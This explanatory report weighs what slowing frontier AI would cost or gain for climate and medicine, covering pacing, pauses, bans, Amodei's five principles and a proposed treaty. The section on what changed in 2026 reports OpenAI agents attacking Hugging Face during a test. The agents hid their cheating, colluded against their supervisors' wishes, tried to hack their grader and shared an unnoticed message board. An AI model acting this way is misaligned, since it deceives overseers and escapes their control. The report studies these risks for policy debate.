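# Using AI to decarbonise and the case for slowing frontier AI

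## Background: decarbonisation, AI and the kinds of slowdown

Decarbonisation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions towards net zero, mainly by replacing coal, oil and gas with energy sources that emit little. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help: engineers use software that learns from data to find gas leaks, reduce energy use in buildings and forecast the output of wind farms. It can also hinder decarbonisation, because the data centres that train and run AI models draw electricity, some of it from coal and gas plants. A growing number of researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies want to slow the most advanced AI because they fear that it could escape human control or help people do great harm. If AI can speed up decarbonisation or medicine, a slowdown may delay those benefits. Whether it does depends a good deal on which AI a policy slows and at what stage.

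### What decarbonising costs

Replacing fossil fuels takes money, and much of it must be spent before the new equipment produces anything. According to *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), a summary of the International Energy Agency's yearly investment review, the world will invest about $2.2 trillion in 2026 in grids, storage, low-emissions fuels, nuclear power, renewables, efficiency and electrification, and about $1.2 trillion in oil, gas and coal. The $2.2 trillion includes nearly $550 billion for grids and $365 billion for solar power. It overstates the extra cost of decarbonising, since countries would spend on grids anyway and a wind farm saves fuel for decades. But paying up front exposes investors to interest rates, and the agency warns that higher financing costs could hit emerging and developing economies hardest.

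Replacing an energy system also takes energy. Ore has to be mined, steel smelted, cement fired, silicon purified for solar panels, batteries made and everything shipped to the site, and for now most of that work runs on fossil fuel. The resulting emissions are called embodied emissions. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines them as the total emissions from producing a good or service, wherever and whenever they occur. The embodied emissions of a rooftop solar panel therefore include those from the coal-powered factory that made it, even if the factory is in another country. Data centres also have embodied emissions, from their concrete, steel and chips.

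Embodied emissions are roughly the energy used to make something multiplied by the carbon released per unit of that energy. *Energy requirements and carbon emissions for a low-carbon energy transition* (Slameršak, Kallis and O'Neill, 2022) applies this calculation to the whole world energy system and estimates average emissions of 195 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the transition, from both building and running the system. It also concludes that the benefits of decarbonising fast far outweigh the extra emissions from the early burst of construction.

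Better design lowers the energy needed to make each turbine, and a cleaner grid lowers the carbon emitted per unit of energy. Turbines installed early then help to power the factories that make later ones, which lowers the emissions from making them. As the researcher Corey Lesk told pv magazine (2022), the more renewables arrive at the start, "the more you can power the transition with renewables". Lesk's estimates leave out storage and transmission, so they are probably too low, but this effect does not depend on the exact figure. A tool that brought clean power forward by a few years would displace fossil fuel sooner and also make the remaining equipment cleaner to build.

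### Narrow and frontier AI

Much of the AI already used in energy is narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task. The IEA's *AI and climate change* describes several uses of this kind. Software can find methane leaks in satellite data so that crews repair them sooner. Optimised control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning can cut a building's energy consumption by around 10%, and a better fuel mix can improve the energy efficiency of cement production by more than 2%. None of these uses requires a system that can also do unrelated tasks.

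Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of making better ones. A single model can write software, summarise research papers and plan an experiment. A model that led the field in 2023 is well behind the frontier in 2026.

Some people expect this work to end in superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of a bill that US legislators Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities match or exceed human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A program that only forecast wind would not meet the first part of this definition, even if it did so better than any meteorologist, because its abilities would be too narrow.

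A policy can slow frontier AI without slowing narrow AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company and check its models and training. These evaluators would have no role at a firm that sells ventilation software. Other policies could slow only narrow AI. The IEA lists limited access to data and security restrictions among the obstacles to using AI in energy. If a government barred utilities from sharing grid data with software makers, it would slow narrow AI in the power sector but not the frontier companies.

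The separation is not perfect. An engineer may ask a frontier model to write the code for a leak detector, so a better general model can indirectly lead to better narrow tools.

### Development and deployment

Deployment means using AI that already exists, while development means making AI more capable. The same distinction is common in climate policy, where installing today's heat pumps and inventing a better one are separate activities with separate budgets. The IPCC likewise treats technology deployment as bringing a technology "into effective application".

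*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would slow AI development but spare deployment. The treaty would restrict both the computing power used to train AI and research into more efficient training methods. For models that predate the agreement, it would forbid post-training (further training that adapts or improves a finished model) above 10²³ computing operations. People could still run many of these models because their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are already public, and the paper concedes that stopping their use would not be feasible. A grid operator that relies on such a model today could keep using it but could not retrain it on a large scale. This concession rests on what governments can enforce, so it gives less assurance to users of a model that a single company keeps on its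 own servers and could switch off.

A rule about release has the opposite effect. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the building of AI data centres until Congress meets several conditions. One is a law requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. On its own, such a law would delay deployment, but companies could keep training stronger models without releasing them.

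The moratorium would slow both the training and the running of AI models, because it covers sites for "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It has to cover both because the same building can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling, whatever the owner uses it for. Existing data centres could stay open, but their owners could not upgrade them.

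The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September is harder to classify. Its sponsors present it as a ban on a future technology and a pause on the most advanced development. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill also covers existing systems. The bill lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' press release credited today's models with automating research to build smarter AI. The magazine is hostile to the bill, but its argument here relies only on the bill's wording and the sponsors' description of current models. If that reading of the definitions is right, a hospital or a grid operator could lose a tool it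 already uses, though nothing in the sponsors' summary suggests that they intend this.

### Pacing, pause and ban

A slowdown is any policy that delays gains in frontier capability. Pacing is the mildest form, in which development continues at a lower rate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses the term to mean that companies take long enough over each model to make it safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Pacing in this sense "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

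A pause is a temporary halt. In March 2023 more than a thousand technologists, academics and business leaders signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. A ban prohibits a technology outright. The Sanders and Casar bill, which has not become law, contains both. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, according to Cappelletti's (2026) Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

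Labels such as "pause", "ban" and "pacing" don't reliably indicate how long a delay would last. A pause that lasts until a regulator finishes its rules has no fixed end. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, have called for a ban on superintelligence, but governments could lift it once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe. Pacing can also delay progress more than a pause. If developers worked at half speed for two years and then returned to their old rate, every later advance would arrive a year late, twice the delay from the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but hopes that pacing would gain "even an extra year or two".

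### Three terms from climate economics

The rebound effect is the extra use of energy that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. If better controls cut a building's energy use by 10%, but cheaper heat leads the occupants to turn up the thermostat and use back 3 percentage points of that saving, the net saving is 7% and the rebound is 30%. A rebound above 100% would leave energy use higher than before. The IEA gives an example of AI causing a rebound, in which self-driving cars draw passengers away from trains and buses. Faster economic growth can have a similar effect, because richer people and busier firms tend to use more energy.

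The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. At an assumed $100 a tonne, a delay that let an extra million tonnes into the air would do $100 million of harm. Economists arrive at the figure by adding up the damage that the tonne causes in each future year and discounting it to the present:

SCC = Σ Dₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Dₜ is the extra damage in year t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future money counts for less than money today. The social cost of carbon depends heavily on r. Damage of $100 fifty years from now counts as about $37 today at a rate of 2%, and as about $9 at 5%. The IPCC notes that the choice of rate is debated because it rests on a judgement about values. The social cost of carbon also depends on how much the rest of the world emits, so there is no single correct figure to use when evaluating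 an AI policy.

An integrated assessment model combines the economy and the climate in one set of equations to compare policies. One kind represents energy, land use and industry in detail and works out how emissions could fall. Another has a simpler economy but includes the damage from warming, so it can compare a policy's costs with its benefits. Economists have used this second kind to estimate the social cost of carbon. Slameršak and colleagues took fourteen pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C from six integrated assessment models. World energy use falls by 44% between 2020 and 2100 in one pathway and rises by 76% in another. The second pathway stays within the limit only because it assumes that people will remove 1,190 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon. These pathways are scenarios that trace what follows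 from a set of assumptions, not forecasts, and a scenario in which AI transforms the energy system would need the same caution.

### The question and the main positions

What would be lost for climate and health if frontier AI advanced more slowly, and what would be gained?

The loss from delay consists of the benefits that disappear or come later because more capable AI arrives later, and it could be large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and on that view even a one-year delay means deaths that medicine could have prevented. But the loss includes only benefits that need a better model than the ones people already have. If a slowdown leaves existing AI in use, the energy that a building saves with today's software is neither a loss nor a gain from the slowdown.

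The main gain from a slowdown is a lower catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. A slowdown may also bring a smaller gain for the climate if it means fewer data centres, whose electricity accounts for about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel.

Some people would press ahead because they expect more capable AI to bring cures and cheap clean energy sooner, and they count every year of delay as a loss. Others would slow frontier development while using existing AI much more widely, because they believe most of the near-term benefits do not depend on the next model. Still others would limit data centres because the emissions are happening now and the promised emissions savings may never come. A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, the moratorium that Sanders proposed in March cites the danger to humanity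 in its findings, and one of its conditions is that new AI data centres must not worsen climate change.

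## The case for pressing ahead with AI

Most people who want to press ahead with AI accept that it carries risks, but they complain that advocates of caution treat waiting as if it did no harm. Medicine and clean energy both depend on research, and if AI can do research, delaying it means later cures and more years of burning fossil fuel.

### The deaths that a delay would allow

About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in principle prevent nearly all of those deaths. On this view, a shortage of skilled people holds medicine back. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, too few to pursue every promising problem. An AI that could do a researcher's whole job would end the shortage, since the computers that trained it could run hundreds of millions of copies at once. Medicine would then have over a thousand times as much research effort.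 If such an AI appeared in 2035, a cure for cancer that might otherwise have come in 2200 could come in 2040.

Delaying AI would postpone every cure that depends on it. About 150,000 people die each day, or about 55 million a year. Nobody knows what share of those deaths medicine developed with AI would eventually prevent, but if it were half, each year of delay would mean that some 27 million people die who could have lived longer. Some people who make this argument still favour a slowdown because they fear a catastrophe from which there is no recovery, but they want advocates of caution to admit that delay would also mean preventable deaths.

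The usual objection is that research needs more than brainpower. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine quickly, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it took much longer. Defenders of AI answer that even if trials took ten years, AI would bring a cancer cure forward by more than a century. They add that capable AI could also work on the bottlenecks, by planning factories and supply chains or by finding ways to show that a drug works without human trials. Replacing human trials is the most speculative of these ideas, because regulators would have to trust a prediction instead of results from patients.

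Bottlenecks postpone the benefits of AI, but they do not always reduce the harm from delaying it. If a trial takes five years, a drug that enters it a year late still reaches patients a year late. The delay does less harm only where drugs already queue for trials or factories, because a new drug would have had to wait anyway. Research alone also does not help people who die of curable diseases because they cannot afford treatment.

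Some defenders of faster progress reject the compromise of building medical AI and leaving general-purpose AI alone, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, since the scanners needed other industries, including large plants to liquefy helium. They therefore expect the biggest gains from AI that can do many kinds of work, though they concede that this breadth also makes it dangerous. The MRI example shows that medical advances rely on other industries, but not that general-purpose AI has to run those industries.

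Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, makes a more immediate version of the argument. Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical records and cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. The US regulator has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, some with good trial results, and Newton objects that "a thought experiment should not outrank a randomized trial". But a slowdown limited to frontier AI would leave these existing devices in use. Newton partly concedes this by asking advocates who mean only frontier models to write an exemption for medicine. Newton's demand for trial evidence also counts against larger promises about future models, since no trial has shown that one will cure cancer.

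### AI as an input to clean energy

Andrew Beebe, managing director of the venture capital firm Obvious Ventures, applies similar reasoning to the climate in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). He begins with the drawbacks. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $420 billion on data centre infrastructure in 2025, and observers expect them to spend $745 billion in 2026. By 2030 data centres will use between 3% and 5% of the world's electricity. Google's emissions were more than 50% higher in 2024 than five years earlier, even though Beebe thinks it worked harder than its peers to find clean power. He weighs these drawbacks against benefits such as those from a Google trial that helped airliners avoid forming contrails.

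Latitude Media's *AI-fueled geothermal and ‘the edge of the possible’* quotes Beebe's broader prediction that "generative science", his term for using AI to produce discoveries, will "shorten the distance" to major advances in geothermal, nuclear and solar power and in batteries. Much of clean energy research is a search. A battery chemist looks for a material with the right properties among a vast number of candidates, and a geothermal company looks for hot rock that it cannot see from the surface. Each laboratory test or exploratory well takes time and money, so a model that picks better candidates saves both. If AI speeds up the search in every one of these fields, slowing AI could delay advances in all of them.

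Beebe has a financial interest in others sharing his optimism. He led a $30 million investment round in Zanskar, which uses AI to find geothermal resources, and his firm is investing a new $360 million fund, according to CleanTechies' *Why Every Company Will Decarbonize & The Climate Investment Arbitrage*. That is no reason to dismiss him, since investors often back what they believe in. An earlier Heatmap News article, which included an interview with him, called it "debatable" whether generative science was yet transforming climate technology.

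James Joaquin, co-founder of Beebe's firm, Obvious, says that most venture money is going to large language models, while Obvious funds "large science models" trained on chemistry, physics and biology. A policy aimed at the most capable general-purpose models might not affect these at all. A limit on computing power could apply to a science model if it were large enough, and a slowdown would also affect chemists who use general models to read papers or write code. Overall, Beebe makes a good case for AI in energy research but a weaker one against slowing frontier AI.

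The Bezos Earth Fund's *AI Can Be a Climate Ally* compares AI to synthetic fertiliser, which takes immense energy to make but supports nearly half the world's food supply. The fund's money comes from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, one of the largest builders of data centres. The comparison is a fair warning against judging a technology by its energy use alone. However, fertiliser has already fed billions of people, while most of the hoped-for climate benefit from AI has yet to arrive.

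### Data centres as buyers of clean power

Some supporters of AI count its demand for electricity as a benefit. The first plants of a new type are expensive, and a utility under pressure to keep bills low has little reason to buy from them. Technology companies can pay more, and they need power at all hours. If they order the first advanced reactors or fusion plants, the builders gain experience and later plants should cost everyone less. A policy that stopped data centres would remove those customers.

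There is some evidence that this is happening. The podcast Climate One reported that technology companies have explored nuclear power as a source of "firm" (always available) carbon-free electricity. The chip designer Nvidia has financed energy and climate companies generously, according to Heatmap News' *Under Huang, Nvidia Became a Major Electricity Tech Backer* (2026). Its investments include the fusion company Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the nuclear company TerraPower.

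Beebe cites McKinsey estimates that the world will spend $7 trillion on data centres through 2030, with 15% to 20% of it going on power. That comes to between $1.05 trillion and $1.4 trillion, or roughly half to two thirds of what the world is investing in clean energy, grids and efficiency in 2026 alone. But these estimates cover all kinds of power, including gas. Google is working with the developer Crusoe on a gas plant of nearly a gigawatt for a data centre campus in Texas. Yet Crusoe also made the case for AI in Fortune (2025), calling it "one of the most powerful tools for building energy and climate solutions".

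The commitment to clean power may not last either. Climate One also reported that Microsoft had backed away from some of its climate goals as its AI business grew. GeekWire has reported that Microsoft is considering dropping or weakening its pledge to use carbon-free energy. Heatmap News warned in November 2026 that Nvidia's funding for energy companies might be drying up. Start-ups that rely on profits from the AI boom could lose that funding if the boom falters, even without a deliberate slowdown.

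If a new data centre uses all the output of a new clean power plant, emissions from electricity are the same as if neither had been built. The climate benefits only if the data centre's order makes later plants cheaper or the plant also supplies other users. The argument that an order will make later plants cheaper is plausible for fusion or advanced nuclear power, where a single early customer can matter a great deal, but much weaker for solar panels, which the world already buys in enormous numbers.

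### Relying on effects that can be predicted

Another argument for speed is a reply to longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has since modelled when to launch advanced AI, set out the longtermist case in his essay *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that faster technology might save billions of lives, but extinction would rule out a future in space that could hold far more than 10²³ people. Even a tiny cut in extinction risk would therefore be worth more than any gain in speed.

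Critics answer that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over such a long period. Economists with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing rule will do in twenty years, and few people would support a ruinous war for benefits expected in a billion years. The critics conclude that AI policy should rest on effects people can foresee with some confidence, such as better medicine and higher incomes. They add that an asteroid could leave the planet lifeless, while AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of their own. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but it would not leave the future empty in the way Bostrom's argument assumes.

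Without the astronomical numbers, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. If a one-year delay cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, it would save 800 million lives on average, while about 55 million people died during the year. Some opponents of a slowdown would accept that delay. They would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, because it would save 80 million lives on average while about 550 million people died. Both calculations are biased towards speed, because they assume that AI would otherwise have prevented all of those deaths from the first day.

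The appeal to predictability does not answer much of the safety case. If AI might kill people within the next ten or twenty years, that risk is a short-term concern and belongs in the same calculation as the cures. Forecasts that AI will soon end most disease are also highly uncertain. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and whether a delay would make it less likely. Those who would press ahead tend to think that the risk is very low and that a delay would barely change it.

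They base the second belief on the history of other technologies. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, found out what went wrong and improved the next version. On this view, a pause would interrupt that process and leave safety researchers to theorise without new models to study. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows what follows if they are right. In its model, AI systems that already exist remain dangerous during a pause, and a pause of δ months adds this much to the total hazard:

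ΔH = w(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

Here w is the monthly hazard at the start of the pause, and m is the rate at which safety research reduces it. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the added hazard is wδ. With a monthly hazard of 0.1%, a year's pause would add 1.2 percentage points and bring no benefit. If m were 0.1, the pause would add only about 0.7 points, and the new knowledge would also make later development safer. A pause is worthwhile when it reduces later risk by more than the hazard it adds, so under the model, pressing ahead makes sense only for people who expect safety research to make little progress during a pause.

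Events in 2026 have weakened the related claim that experience with AI has been reassuring. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its models had hacked another firm, Hugging Face, during a security test. Testing arguably exposed the fault, as the argument from history predicts. But engineers can learn from a plane crash because the damage is limited, and the people who want a slowdown fear an AI accident with unlimited damage.

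### How much delay supporters would accept

Some people oppose any pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that steadily improving chips and a surge of investment drive AI forward, and that a pause would probably break the momentum investment depends on and bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little money and slow progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone now alive would die anyway. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. Her reply is a persuasive reason to think a pause would not end investment permanently, but investors could still take years to return.

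In *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, an opinion article in TIME, Kumar (2026) opposes even the mildest form of slowdown. Ravi Kumar S heads Cognizant, which other firms hire to put AI to use. According to Barchart, he has said that the gap between what AI can do and what businesses gain from it widens as the technology advances. Cognizant makes money by closing that gap. Cognizant's research also suggests that many firms have more pressing needs than a better model. Two thirds of the world's 2,000 largest companies have seen no measurable productivity gains from AI, and a quarter have paused deployments, according to Constellation Research's *Cognizant aims to underwrite AI enterprise results*.

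Others reject a pause but would accept pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but takes seriously the idea of adjusting the speed to what institutions can handle. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed an open letter on preparing to pace the frontier, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Zvi observes that many opponents of the letter want better chatbots and doctors, as do most of its signatories. The signatories hope to avoid a sudden leap to superintelligence.

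In *Against SURA* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander describes a "Plan C" in which the safety-minded companies build up a lead over their rivals and then stop together, perhaps for two months or six. They use that time, and the help of AI systems that are almost superintelligent, to make the final system safe, and release it just before a less careful company catches up. Alexander offers this as a fallback and would prefer a global pause lasting decades. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the plan is much the same as open acceleration, because in both cases people who trust themselves race to build powerful AI before anyone else. The two do require the same speed until the final months, so whether Plan C is safer depends on how much researchers could achieve in those months while working with the most dangerous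 systems yet built.

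## The case for slowing frontier AI while using what exists

Many people who want to slow frontier AI expect as much benefit from it as those who want to press ahead. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, a former biologist. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants companies to improve their models more slowly because he thinks safety work has fallen behind.

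The computer scientist Emma Pierson argued for slowing frontier AI development in *The Atlantic* in June 2026, although she could benefit personally from a cure for cancer. Her position does not settle how dangerous AI is, but it does answer the complaint that advocates of caution overlook the sick, since delay directly harms someone waiting for a cure. A catastrophe could also kill that person before any cure arrived.

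If a slowdown of one or two years postponed every medical advance by the same amount, Amodei's estimate of five to ten years would become six to twelve. That would be too late for some patients. A slowdown would not delay advances that come from existing models.

### What changed in 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. One is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A better model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, which arrives sooner and does the same for the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. By September Amodei thought the process was starting across the industry and that progress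 had been "drastically faster" since about the summer. He worries that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models.

His other reason is that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) took part, looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their human supervisors had asked. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

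Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is his judgement, and a single incident cannot show how quickly capabilities will grow. But the incident is good evidence that training can produce organised behaviour that the developer neither wants nor notices in time. Amodei also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to blame one careless company.

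### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. He compares studying their alignment, meaning whether an AI acts as its developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can study the faults directly and test fixes. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if companies spent it on alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

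His reasoning about 2023 invites an objection. If the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about those of 2026, today's models may be too weak to teach them about superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this objection, although it opposes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Safety researchers need powerful systems to study, because findings from weaker ones may not carry over. They may also need highly capable AI to do alignment research alongside them. If so, slowing the frontier would slow safety research too, and the world would reach the dangerous stage later but not much better prepared.

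Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing would itself make safety research less effective, because developers who want to be first give up some caution for speed. This is a good argument against a race, but it doesn't show how much researchers can learn from weaker models.

Pacing answers part of the objection, because companies would keep training stronger models and safety researchers would keep getting them. The amount of safety work people finish before each gain in capability is what matters, and a company can increase it by moving staff to safety work. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter article on Amodei's second essay, that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more.

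Zvi Mowshowitz doubts a more basic assumption, Amodei's view that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, an extra year or two of careful engineering may not be enough.

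### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, and the evaluators would report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some forms of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other complied.

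In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
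3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One method is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the fifth principle, a company could not train or deploy a model above a set level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. This rule would require a way to measure capability, and Amodei has credited OpenAI with proposing one.

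Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The delay to progress would be shorter than that, because researchers could go on working with the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, a 90-day wait would set them back 15 days, since the new model would have let them do the same work in 75. If it would double their speed, they would lose 45 days. The rule would therefore delay progress only slightly while AI gives modest help with research, and much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly, which is when Amodei most wants to slow progress.

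Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which its staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). That is fair, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it would take nearly nine such delays in a row to gain a single year. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would have to come mainly from rules that bind the whole industry.

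The five principles would not stop a firm from selling software that reads mammograms or forecasts wind. Anthropic, however, has voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse, so a drug company that wants the newest one has to wait.

### Companies as their own police

After the first essay, Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wants the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise any part that got in its way.

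Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would not be independent if AI companies' backers matched industry salaries, but that many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking if they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them. He expects the arrangement to resemble the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than bank supervision.

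In the November essay, Amodei answers some of this criticism. He now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that defected could put the public at risk. He would let the government block a model, and he opposes weakening AI companies' liability for harm they carelessly cause. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, strongly agrees with him about liability and the states. Karpf's question about pay remains, since licensed testers could also hope for jobs at the companies they test. Until Congress acts, Anthropic's commitments are voluntary, and Parekh reports that Amodei calls them experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently.

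### Rivals who might not slow down

A company or country that slows down may hand the lead to a competitor. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China slowed down as well.

Amodei proposes to slow China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and by denying Chinese developers remote use of data centres abroad. American companies would also guard their model weights and crack down on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). If these measures slowed China as much as pacing slowed the United States, the United States would keep its lead. But they could also make China less willing to join the agreement that Amodei wants as his third step.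 The two governments have at least begun to cooperate. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the logic of a race with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. In one version, two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

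They think this example leaves out the dangers that racing poses to the country that races. Hurrying raises its own risk of losing control of AI and may provoke a rival into a preventive war. Even if it wins, it may not be able to dominate the losers. Suppose, for illustration, that these dangers take 1.5 points from a country that races. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 points, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a rival who also races is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 points from holding back alone. Each country now does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so inspections and promises that both can check become valuable.

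This argument is persuasive as long as each side believes the other might hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that a country can influence what its rival does. Political leaders may make that harder. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

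### A treaty to halt the frontier

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further than Amodei in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that developers are not on track to find out in time. They would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence until there is a solution, which could take decades.

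They propose to deal with rivals by including them in the pause. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition, attract other states with access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions or stronger measures against those that refused to join.

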